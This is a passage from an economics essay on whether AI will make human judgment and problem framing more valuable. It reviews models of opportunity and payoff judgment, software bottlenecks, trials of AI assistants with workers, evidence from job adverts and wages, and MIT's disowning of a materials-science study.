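The same three economists later built a model that comes much closer to premise 3. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides a worker's abilities into implementation skill, which is skill at execution, and two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is close to problem finding. Payoff judgment is the ability to tell which action to take once the situation is known.

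In the basic model, a worker improves something in rounds. In each round, the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, which measures opportunity judgment. A worker who spots one carries it out and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. The rounds continue until the worker fails to spot an improvement.

Let V be the total value the worker can expect to produce. With probability γ, the worker gains M and is then back in the starting position, with V still to come. Otherwise the worker gets nothing more. So:

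V = γ(M + V)

Multiplying out gives V = γM + γV. Subtracting γV from both sides gives V(1 − γ) = γM, and therefore:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose the hospital has two managers, and each improvement is worth 1. The first manager spots an improvement half the time, so γ is 0.5 and V is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The second has a γ of 0.8, so V is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The second manager is only 60% more likely to spot an improvement in each round but produces four times as much value, because every improvement brings a chance to find another.

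Suppose both managers now get an AI tool that makes improvements easier to carry out. In the model, such a tool lets people put less effort into each improvement and still gain more from it. If the tool doubles M, the managers produce 2 and 8. The last row of the table shows the result if the tool also raises both managers' γ to 0.8.

| | First manager | Second manager | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
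| No AI | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| AI doubles M | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| AI doubles M and both have γ = 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The second row illustrates the argument for premise 3. Before AI, raising a manager's γ from 0.5 to 0.8 was worth 3 to the hospital. With AI it is worth 6, so AI complements opportunity judgment in the economist's sense. But the ratio between the two managers' outputs hasn't changed, so if pay followed output, the second manager would still earn four times as much as the first. People who say that judgment will become more valuable rarely say whether they mean the gap or the ratio.

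The numbers are also on the high side, because they are calculated as if the tenth improvement were as easy to find as the first. In their fuller model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that opportunities become harder to find. If the second manager has an 80% chance of spotting the first improvement but only a 50% chance each time after that, V falls from 4 to 1.6, although doubling M still doubles V.

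### What happens if AI finds the improvements too

The second row depends on γ staying the same when the tool arrives, an assumption that Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The assumption suits many earlier tools. They cite a 2018 study by Teodoridis of researchers who got access to Microsoft's Kinect, a machine-vision device for the Xbox games console. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who were better at seeing uses for the device benefited more. Unlike a Kinect, however, a language model can suggest what to study.

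In the third row of the table, the hospital's two managers produce 16 between them, compared with 5 before AI. But the second manager's talent for noticing things no longer earns anything extra, because everyone with the tool has it. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2, that framing stays with people.

Raising the first manager's γ above about 0.71, still short of 0.8, would be enough to make the gap smaller than it was before AI, even though M had doubled. But if AI raised each manager's γ by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.9, they would produce 3 and 18, and good judgment would be worth far more than in the basic model. The value of judgment therefore depends heavily on whether AI's suggestions give more help to people who have few ideas or to people who already have many.

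Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a firm would do better without the person. They assume that an automated system's judgment is fixed before the work starts and is never better than a person's. Suppose a system is three-quarters as good as the second manager at spotting improvements, which gives it a γ of 0.6. Its V is then 1.5 times its gain from each improvement, compared with 4 times for the manager. To match the manager, it would need to gain about 2.7 times as much from each improvement, by executing the work better or at lower cost. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because they make the people who use them more productive.

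This argument is good for software that follows fixed rules, but less convincing for an AI agent that can abandon its plan halfway through and try another. If a system reached a γ of 0.9, its V would be 9 times its gain from each improvement, more than double the manager's. So the formula that makes small differences between people valuable would also make a small AI lead over people very hard to overcome.

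### Why payoff judgment is different

Agrawal and colleagues find that payoff judgment, unlike opportunity judgment, doesn't always complement AI, even when AI has no payoff judgment itself. A doctor who has diagnosed a patient still needs to know which treatment to give. If AI makes diagnoses more accurate, only a doctor who knows the treatments can make much use of the extra accuracy.

People make less effort when they have a good tool, which complicates the argument. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and that knowing the right treatment is worth 100 for each patient diagnosed correctly and nothing for the others. That knowledge is then worth an average of 80 per patient. With an AI tool, accuracy might rise to 85% if the doctor makes slightly less effort, and the knowledge would be worth 85. If the doctor makes much less effort, accuracy might fall to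 75%, and the value would fall to 75. Even then, the doctor could prefer to use the tool, because the saved effort might matter more than the lost accuracy.

In Agrawal and colleagues' medical example, the AI's help always outweighs the lost effort, so payoff judgment is a complement to the AI. They show that this need not be true of other tools. In one version of the model, the two effects cancel, so payoff judgment is worth the same with or without the tool.

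This matters because the prediction leaves people to decide what to do with AI's answers. If people check those answers less carefully when their tools are good, knowing what to do with a right answer may become less valuable.

### Why inequality might fall and then rise

AI can narrow the differences between workers at first and widen them later. Suppose the hospital's analyst builds excellent timetables but spots an improvement only half the time. Each improvement is worth 4, so by the formula the analyst produces 4. A nurse spots improvements 80% of the time but is slow with the software, so each improvement is worth only 0.5 after costs, and the nurse produces 2.

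A modest AI tool helps the nurse more, because the nurse had more trouble with execution. If it raises the gain per improvement to 5 for the analyst and 1.25 for the nurse, they both produce 5. A much better tool does nearly all the execution for both of them, so an improvement is worth 6 whoever spots it. The analyst's one improvement then produces 6, and the nurse's four produce 24. The analyst originally led by 2, and the nurse now leads by 18.

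Agrawal and colleagues find the same pattern across a whole workforce, with inequality falling and then rising, provided workers differ enough in execution skill relative to their differences in opportunity judgment. If workers differ only in judgment, better tools increase inequality from the start. They suggest that computers have already reached the stage where inequality rises, while AI, which had mostly narrowed differences within workplaces when they wrote, may still be in the stage where it falls. This is a possible reading of the evidence, but the model doesn't predict when the rise will begin. If AI also narrows differences in opportunity judgment, this mechanism may never increase inequality.

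Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, reach a similarly irregular result in a different way. In their model, productivity depends heavily on tasks that too few people can do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. As AI improves, productivity and inequality can therefore move in the same direction at one stage and in opposite directions at another.

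### The value of a bottleneck

Judgment may also become more valuable because the value of other work depends on it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which poor work on one task reduces the value of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a planner at the hospital spends half the day on the timetable and half persuading surgeons to accept it. Each task gets a quality score from 0 to 1, and the job's value is the two scores multiplied together. Half a day on each gives scores of 0.6 and 0.6, so the job is worth 0.36. Then AI takes over the timetable and does it only as well as the planner did, scoring 0.6. The planner can now spend all day persuading surgeons, which raises that score to 0.9. The job is now worth 0.54, an increase of 50%.

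Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and find that it can raise workers' income when AI automates part of a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies it to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans argues that this can happen if the last 10% determines how good the service is and improves with attention. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might work out a better strategy for the client. If extra attention wouldn't improve the service, the firm may need fewer lawyers. Gans also warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once an employer could plausibly automate the last 10% as well.

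### Deciding, executing and delivering software

Software is the best place to look for such a bottleneck, because AI has taken over so much of the coding. Arvind Narayanan described one in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides software work into three layers. Deciding covers understanding customers, writing the specification and planning. Executing covers coding and debugging. Delivering covers testing the software, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. He says AI is compressing only execution, which was "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with.

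If each layer takes a third of the time and AI makes execution ten times faster, the total becomes:

1/3 + (1/3 ÷ 10) + 1/3 = 0.70

The project takes 70% as long as before, so the same engineers can finish about 43% more projects. Even if execution took no time, they could finish only 50% more than before.

The same calculation shows why the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Deciding and delivering have gone from 67% of the engineers' time to 95%. An engineer who could decide twice as fast would have shortened a project by 17% before AI, and would shorten it by 24% now. The value of judgment rises here in proportion as well as in absolute terms, which it didn't in the example of the two managers.

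The one-third figure is a rough guess. An earlier essay, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), cites a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Making coding ten times faster would cut total time by about 8% at the low end of that range and about 55% at the high end, where a firm could more than double its output.

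### How much more software developers release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain in coding turns into finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and internal Microsoft records of who used which AI tool. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, and focused on the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

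The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Together they raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, while the number of releases, or packaged versions published for others to use, rose by only 30%.

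These figures fit Narayanan's calculation surprisingly well. If developers spent the same time on execution, a 180% increase in commits would mean it became 2.8 times as fast. If execution is a third of the work, output should then rise by 27%. The match is partly luck, since commits don't measure speed and one release may contain far more than another. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that coding was most of the work.

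Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, such as reviewing the code or preparing a release. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means plenty of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other, while a value near 0 means the two are needed in almost fixed proportions. They estimated a value of 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. At that value, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did all the later stages as before. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, had already raised releases by about 10%, roughly the most that faster coding alone could achieve.

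The study has weaknesses as evidence for premise 3. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were becoming busier. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it, which is far below the effect of AI agents but large enough that timing could explain part of that effect. The study also doesn't show that the bottleneck is judgment. A release can wait because nobody has decided what it should do, or because a colleague hasn't got round to reviewing it. The study didn't measure pay either, and people who work at a bottleneck don't necessarily earn more.

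App store data suggest that choosing what to build is part of the problem. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together still collected about the same number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Perhaps people used AI to build many apps that nobody wanted, which would make knowing what people want more valuable. But Demirer and colleagues point out that users have limited attention, so good new apps may also go unnoticed.

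### Whether AI will take over the other layers

The obvious objection to Narayanan's account is that AI is starting to take on deciding and delivering too. Demirer and colleagues' own results support this. Agents that developers supervise raised releases by 20%, about twice the most that a tool that only writes code could achieve, which suggests that they already help with later stages. Agents that work alone increased pull requests (finished changes submitted for review) more than commits. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of production and that the gap between coding and releases may narrow.

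AI also seems to spread from one task to the next. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it already does an adjacent one. One plausible reason is that a firm loses time whenever AI hands work to a person. If so, deciding and delivering are more exposed to automation because they sit on either side of execution.

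At first, this spread would strengthen premise 3 for the remaining work. If AI made both execution and delivery ten times faster, a project would take 40% of the original time, and deciding would account for 83% of that. People who were good at deciding would be extremely valuable. If AI then made deciding ten times faster too, the project would take 10% of the original time, and those people would lose their advantage. A skill can therefore keep gaining value until shortly before AI takes it over, so a rising premium for judgment today is weak evidence that the premium will last.

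Narayanan replies that AI isn't reliable enough to work unsupervised. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he describes tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His team measures reliability by whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes in its surroundings, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways people can repair.

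How much work an agent saves depends on its consistency as well as its accuracy. Suppose two agents each write 100 letters to the hospital's patients and get 70 right. The first gets wrong only the 30 letters to patients who need an interpreter, so the hospital can give those to a person and let the agent send the rest. The second's mistakes could be in any of the letters, so someone has to read all 100. Benchmarks usually score both agents at 70%, but the second saves the hospital much less work.

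This argument is strong for 2026 but weaker for the longer term. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving and make automation easier. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give two further reasons why the outer layers will last. One is that societies can use law and professional norms to hold a person accountable for what software does, even if AI no longer needs supervision. Like other "should" reasons, this one would still hold if AI improved, but it might keep few people in work.

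Their other reason is that people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones. Once AI can make a decision well, every firm can get it made cheaply, so it no longer gives any firm an advantage. Firms then compete on harder decisions that AI can't yet make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process, because software keeps growing more complex. Their argument explains why there may always be harder decisions to make, but it doesn't explain why people would stay better than AI at making them, and the humans on chess teams did not stay better.

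## Which skills AI has complemented so far

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's models, judgment could become more valuable when execution takes less work. To test whether this has happened, researchers need to compare people with different skills as they start using a new technology. Office computers are a useful first case because economists have decades of pay records for the people whose tasks the computers took over.

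### Two clerks and the computer

In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock lists and worked out prices. Both jobs were full of routine procedures, and software later took over many of them. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate how employment and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, changed in each job:

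| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks no longer had to do filing and basic arithmetic, which left them with the discrepancies that take training to resolve. Inventory clerks still counted stock and stacked shelves, but computers did the tracking and pricing calculations.

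The model assumes that each worker has to do every task in the job that a machine doesn't do, and that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. If a machine takes over a job's simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay tends to rise. If it takes over the expert tasks, many more people can do what is left, so employment tends to rise and pay to fall.

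They tested this on 303 US occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, treating rare words that belong to one field as a sign of specialised work. According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, a less technical account of the research, wages rose by 18% when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures spread: someone one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84% of people.)

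The explanation is not conclusive. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk got more done and firms didn't need more of the work. The vocabulary score also measures specialised knowledge, which is different from judgment. A hospital manager can show good judgment by asking a useful question in plain words, which the score could miss.

Still, under this framework the change raises pay only if framing is scarcer than execution, a condition that people who make the prediction rarely mention. Suppose AI takes over building the hospital's timetables and leaves the analyst to decide which timetable to build. If few people can make that decision well, the analyst is in the position of the accounting clerk. If half the staff could have made it, and only the building was difficult, the analyst is in the position of the inventory clerk,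 and more people will do the job for less money.

A change in expertise alone also doesn't produce both more jobs and better pay. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations gained both when they acquired additional tasks. So for AI to produce a large number of well-paid problem solvers, it would have to create new work as well as remove the easy parts of old work.

The same task can also be expert work in one job and routine in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of basic coding, which may be a minor chore for a senior software engineer but is a junior developer's specialism. An AI that codes could therefore raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior developer's, which is one reason economists watch the employment of young workers.

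### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

Most early trials of generative AI found that it helped weaker workers more than strong ones. The best known is Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 customer support agents whose firm introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and that novice and lower-skilled agents improved by roughly 30–34% while the most experienced barely changed. Trials with management consultants and software developers found the same pattern. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

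Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the other agents. If so, AI substituted for experience, and the skill of knowing what to do next in a familiar kind of conversation lost value.

A later experiment suggests that AI can even make the best workers perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half could see an AI's diagnosis of each customer's problem and its proposed solution, which they could send, edit or ignore. Access to the AI raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Slightly more of the top fifth's customers also came back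 with the same problem within three days.

Top agents used the AI in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest. But when they used it, they spent about 27% longer away from each customer, attending to other chats, and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the tool disrupting a routine that had worked well. The effects at either extreme call for some caution, because the average gain across all agents was only 0.04 points, which looks small beside 0.81 for a fifth of them. Also, when agents are sorted by one month's ratings, their ratings tend to move back towards the average the next month, with or without AI. Only a comparison with similar agents who lacked the tool removes that drift.

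On average, the AI didn't affect whether customers had to come back. Alibaba hadn't changed its rules on what agents could offer, so agents could use the AI to explain a refund policy faster but not to improve it.

These results come from models that are now very old. The more recent trial by Cruces and colleagues, run in Argentina in late 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used a task closer to problem solving. Each of the 1,174 participants, aged 25 to 45, received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to diagnose the problem and propose a remedy. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant.

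AI narrowed the gap in scores between participants with more and less education by about three-quarters, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Both groups improved, the more educated by 0.83 standard deviations and the less educated by 1.24. The less educated group with AI did much better than the more educated group without it.

AI did more than tidy up people's prose. The researchers separately scored whether each participant had identified the root cause of the business's trouble, and with AI the two groups were almost equally likely to find it. Diagnosing a cause is an important part of framing a problem, and here AI substituted for the advantage that education gave people in doing so. Some of that advantage returned when participants answered follow-up questions without the assistant.

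The chat records may explain why a small gap remained while people had the tool. Both groups sent almost three messages on average, and about two-thirds of users just asked the AI to draft the reply. But the more educated participants gave it more detailed guidance and were more likely to work through the task in a structured way. The boss had already noticed the problem and collected the relevant evidence, so the trial provides little evidence about who would have spotted it themselves.

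### Trials in which stronger workers pulled ahead

The most important result in the other direction comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random selection of 640 small business owners access to an AI adviser built on GPT-4. Access had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

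Most importantly for premise 3, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. In a 2026 article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, they say the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to filter them.

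That interpretation is plausible, but the researchers grouped owners by how well their businesses had performed. Successful owners may also have more savings, a better location or a relative who can look after the shop, all of which make good advice easier to follow. The trial shows that something about successful owners complemented AI, and judgment is the leading candidate.

Some studies of skilled work also found that AI helped more experienced or more able people most. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains from AI went mainly to experienced developers, and a university debating competition, in which AI helped the stronger debaters more.

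The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. When a support agent handles a common refund request, the AI's suggestion is usually sound and the agent can simply use it. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get ten suggestions that sound reasonable, but only two may suit the shop and one might ruin it. AI seems to reduce differences between people when they can use its answer as it stands, and to increase them when they have to choose. Either pattern would fit the predicted fall and later rise in inequality, but no trial has followed the same workers for long enough to observe both.

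One experiment comes close to testing problem finding, although it tested firms, not individual workers. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This prompted them to look for uses in more parts of the business. They found 44% more uses than the other startups, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

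This is strong evidence that noticing where to apply AI is valuable, but weaker evidence that people who are good at noticing will earn more, because the firms improved after receiving a set of examples. If examples are enough, problem finding may spread easily and not stay scarce for long. The biggest revenue gains went to firms at or above the 90th percentile, so the examples may have helped more where firms already had some other advantage. Demand for labour didn't change at the firms that received the examples.

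### Knowing how reliable you are

Sorting people by past success mixes many skills together. A group of economists has tried to measure one skill directly, calibration, which means knowing how likely you are to be right. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer in a set is well calibrated if 90% of the answers are right. If only 60% are right, they are overconfident and will tend to overrule good advice.

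For *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. They gave some participants an AI's estimate for half the photographs and used the other half to measure how accurate and well calibrated each participant was without AI. Participants also took a short intelligence test.

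AI raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain varied with both traits. If ability and calibration are each measured in standard deviations from the average, the researchers' estimates give:

gain from AI = 6.16 − (2.16 × ability) + (1.35 × calibration)

Putting in values one standard deviation above and below average produces these gains, in percentage points:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
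|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

AI therefore substituted for skill at judging ages and complemented the skill of knowing one's limits. AI also helped people with lower intelligence scores more, but including those scores in the analysis hardly changed the result for calibration. Few other studies separate a form of judgment from general ability this clearly.

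About 80% of participants were overconfident, and 68% of those who had the AI's help did worse than if they had copied its answers. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculate that AI would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the people with the most to gain from advice often overestimated themselves.

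The same pattern appears among professionals, but it is weak. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more from AI. That difference is about as large as the average gain from AI, which raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. But the result is not statistically significant under several reasonable alternative analyses, including one that uses another standard measure of calibration. Martin, who also worked on the original experiment, presents the findings as associations, not as effects of calibration.

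Calibration may be teachable. In an experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had help calibrating their confidence were more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, unlike those of the other participants. But they were already slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice.

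These results also suggest how calibration could lose its value. It complements AI most while people and AI are each sometimes right when the other is wrong. The AI in the photograph experiment was more accurate than about 94% of the people, but the best people could still beat it. Someone working with such a system has to keep deciding whether to trust its answer or their own. If AI became better than everyone on every photograph, the best policy would be to always accept its answer, which a firm could easily teach.

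### Getting more out of AI

If people mostly direct AI instead of doing the work, skill at directing AI might matter more than skill at the work. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested whether these are different skills. It analysed how 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models from 2024.

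People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71% right, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got only 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by about 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised it by about 16, although Llama alone did worse than the average person. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't only copying its answers.

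The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among participants whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. Even at the higher figure, solo ability left at least 38% of the differences in ability with AI unexplained.

AI also roughly halved the value of solo ability. Suppose one person working alone gets 50% of the questions right and another gets 73%. With AI, the same difference in solo ability would matter about as much as the difference between 50% and 61%. Skill at working with AI, by contrast, helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right.

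To find out what this skill consists of, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what information the AI had and what it still needed. A high scorer might explain which step of a proof had already failed, while a low scorer might paste in the question again. People with higher scores got better replies and did better with AI, but they did no better alone. The same person also got better replies on questions where they scored higher than usual. Because the scores come from the messages, they may partly measure good writing. Even after controlling for length, spelling and complexity, Riedl and Weidmann don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

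They expect better AI to make this skill more valuable, but their evidence compares easy and hard questions for the same two models rather than one generation of models with the next. They also recommend training AI to adapt to its users, because in their data only the human adapted. An AI that asked which step had failed would make up for the low scorer's vague message, and the high scorer would lose some of the advantage.

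Managing several AI agents appears to draw on the same skills as managing people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), Weidmann, Xu and Deming had 249 people lead small teams through puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each team member had clues that the others lacked, and the leader had to draw out those clues and decide on an answer. Each leader led six human teams and six AI teams.

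People who were good at one were usually good at the other, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The better leaders asked more questions and took turns more often, but they didn't write more. They also scored higher on tests of intelligence, reading emotions and economic decision-making. Age, gender and education made no difference.

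This supports the common claim that more people will work like managers, and it suggests that existing managers have a head start. But Weidmann and colleagues designed the AI agents to stand in for human coworkers, and gave each one a few facts to share. If an agent could read every file in the hospital, a leader would not need to draw out facts that only that agent knew.

### What job adverts and wages add

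Job adverts cover whole economies and often state a salary, whereas trials last minutes or weeks and measure performance instead of pay. *Complement or substitute?* (2024), by Elina Mäkelä and Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, analyses 12 million US job adverts from 2018 to 2023. As AI jobs became more common, employers asked more often for digital literacy, teamwork and resilience, both in those jobs and in other jobs in the same industries and regions. They asked less often for skills such as customer service and reviewing text. Mäkelä and Stephany estimate that the complementary effect was up to 50% larger than the substitution effect.

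This is evidence that AI complements some human skills, such as resilience, but not the ones in the prediction, such as problem framing. Most of the adverts also appeared before ChatGPT, when an "AI job" usually meant building machine learning systems, so they are a poor guide to what a firm wants from an accountant who uses AI agents in 2026.

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a January 2026 study by the International Monetary Fund, found that employers in advanced economies asked for at least one newly emerging skill in about one in ten job adverts. In Britain and the United States, advertised pay for those jobs was about 3% higher. Many of the skills were in information technology, so this premium too could reflect a shortage of technical specialists.

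Job adverts record what employers say they want, which may differ from whom they hire and what they pay. Employers can easily add "strategic thinker" to an advert, and they tend to add it for senior posts, which pay more anyway. Adverts also miss changes in existing employees' work. If a hospital promotes a nurse who keeps finding ways to shorten the queue, vacancy data won't show that problem finding led to the promotion.

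Wage data avoid some of these difficulties, and not all of them show highly educated workers benefiting most. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that exposure to generative AI was associated with higher pay for workers with little education. The association weakened as education rose and became negative for people with master's degrees and above. The paper suggests this is because AI lets less skilled workers do tasks once reserved for experts and makes experts harder to tell apart. Exposure was still associated with higher pay in specialisms with little competition.

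That exception fits what economists know about older technologies. According to research by Autor and others, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, workers in new kinds of work earn a premium because few people yet have the expertise. Problem framing could earn a premium for the same reason, but only while the skill remained hard to find.

### The study that MIT disowned

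For about six months, supporters of the prediction could cite a study that seemed to answer most of these doubts. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing new materials.

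The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. Its explanation was that AI had taken over much of the work of generating ideas, and that the top scientists were better at judging which of its suggestions were worth testing. Newspapers covered the paper widely. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, and David Autor, co-author of the expertise framework, both praised it.

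In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the technology worked and how the company had benefited from it. Acemoglu and Autor couldn't resolve the scientist's concerns and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It didn't publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

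None of the paper's figures can therefore count as evidence. It was the only study that seemed to show, in a real company over a long period, that AI rewards experts for judgment in particular, so the prediction has lost that support. The trial in Kenya still suggests that choosing among AI's suggestions matters, but it sorted people by business success, not by judgment. The photograph experiment still links one form of judgment to larger gains, but the task was guessing people's ages.

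Even if the paper had been sound, it would have supported only part of the prediction. It described AI proposing materials and people picking the promising ones, a division of labor that would have helped people who check AI's work and hurt those who hoped to make a living from having ideas. Its withdrawal doesn't show that the opposite is true. The question is roughly where it was before November 2024, except that there are now some smaller and more careful experiments.

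### Whether anyone has isolated problem framing

None of these studies separates problem framing from the other things that make people good at their jobs. Caplin and colleagues separated calibration from intelligence, but they chose the question and it had a known answer. Riedl and Weidmann separated skill with AI from skill at the task, but they also gave people the questions. The leadership experiment controlled for intelligence and typing speed, but the remaining skill was largely social skill at drawing out information. The successful owners in Kenya could have had any mix of ability, experience and money. The startup experiment changed how hard firms looked for opportunities but didn't measure who was good at finding them.

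Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi measured problem finding in individuals in the Chicago art studio, but none of these trials combined a measure like theirs with access to AI.

Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers could give several hundred hospital employees the same records and ask each to propose something worth fixing. Judges would rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would also measure everyone's intelligence, seniority and social skill. Later, every participant would get a fresh set of records, choose a problem and try to solve it. The researchers would randomly assign a third of them to do this without AI, a third with an AI that only carried out instructions, and a third with an AI that also suggested problems.

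If premise 3 is right, people who had proposed better problems at the start should gain more from the AI that only follows instructions than equally intelligent, senior and sociable colleagues do. The third group, whose AI also makes suggestions, would test premise 2. If good problem finders had no extra gain in that group, their skill would have been valuable only because the second group's AI wasn't allowed to make suggestions.

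## Checking AI's work and learning to judge it

Premise 4 is that people can check AI's work and learn the judgment this requires. In the hospital, an AI agent might produce 50 plausible timetables in a morning. A manager who needs half a day to check whether one is safe can get through only two a day, and a trainee who has never built a timetable may not know what to look for.

### Why checking could become the limit

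Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this mismatch. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. In its simplest form, the model is:

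cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ effective computing power

cost of checking = checker's wage × time until the outcome appears ÷ checker's experience

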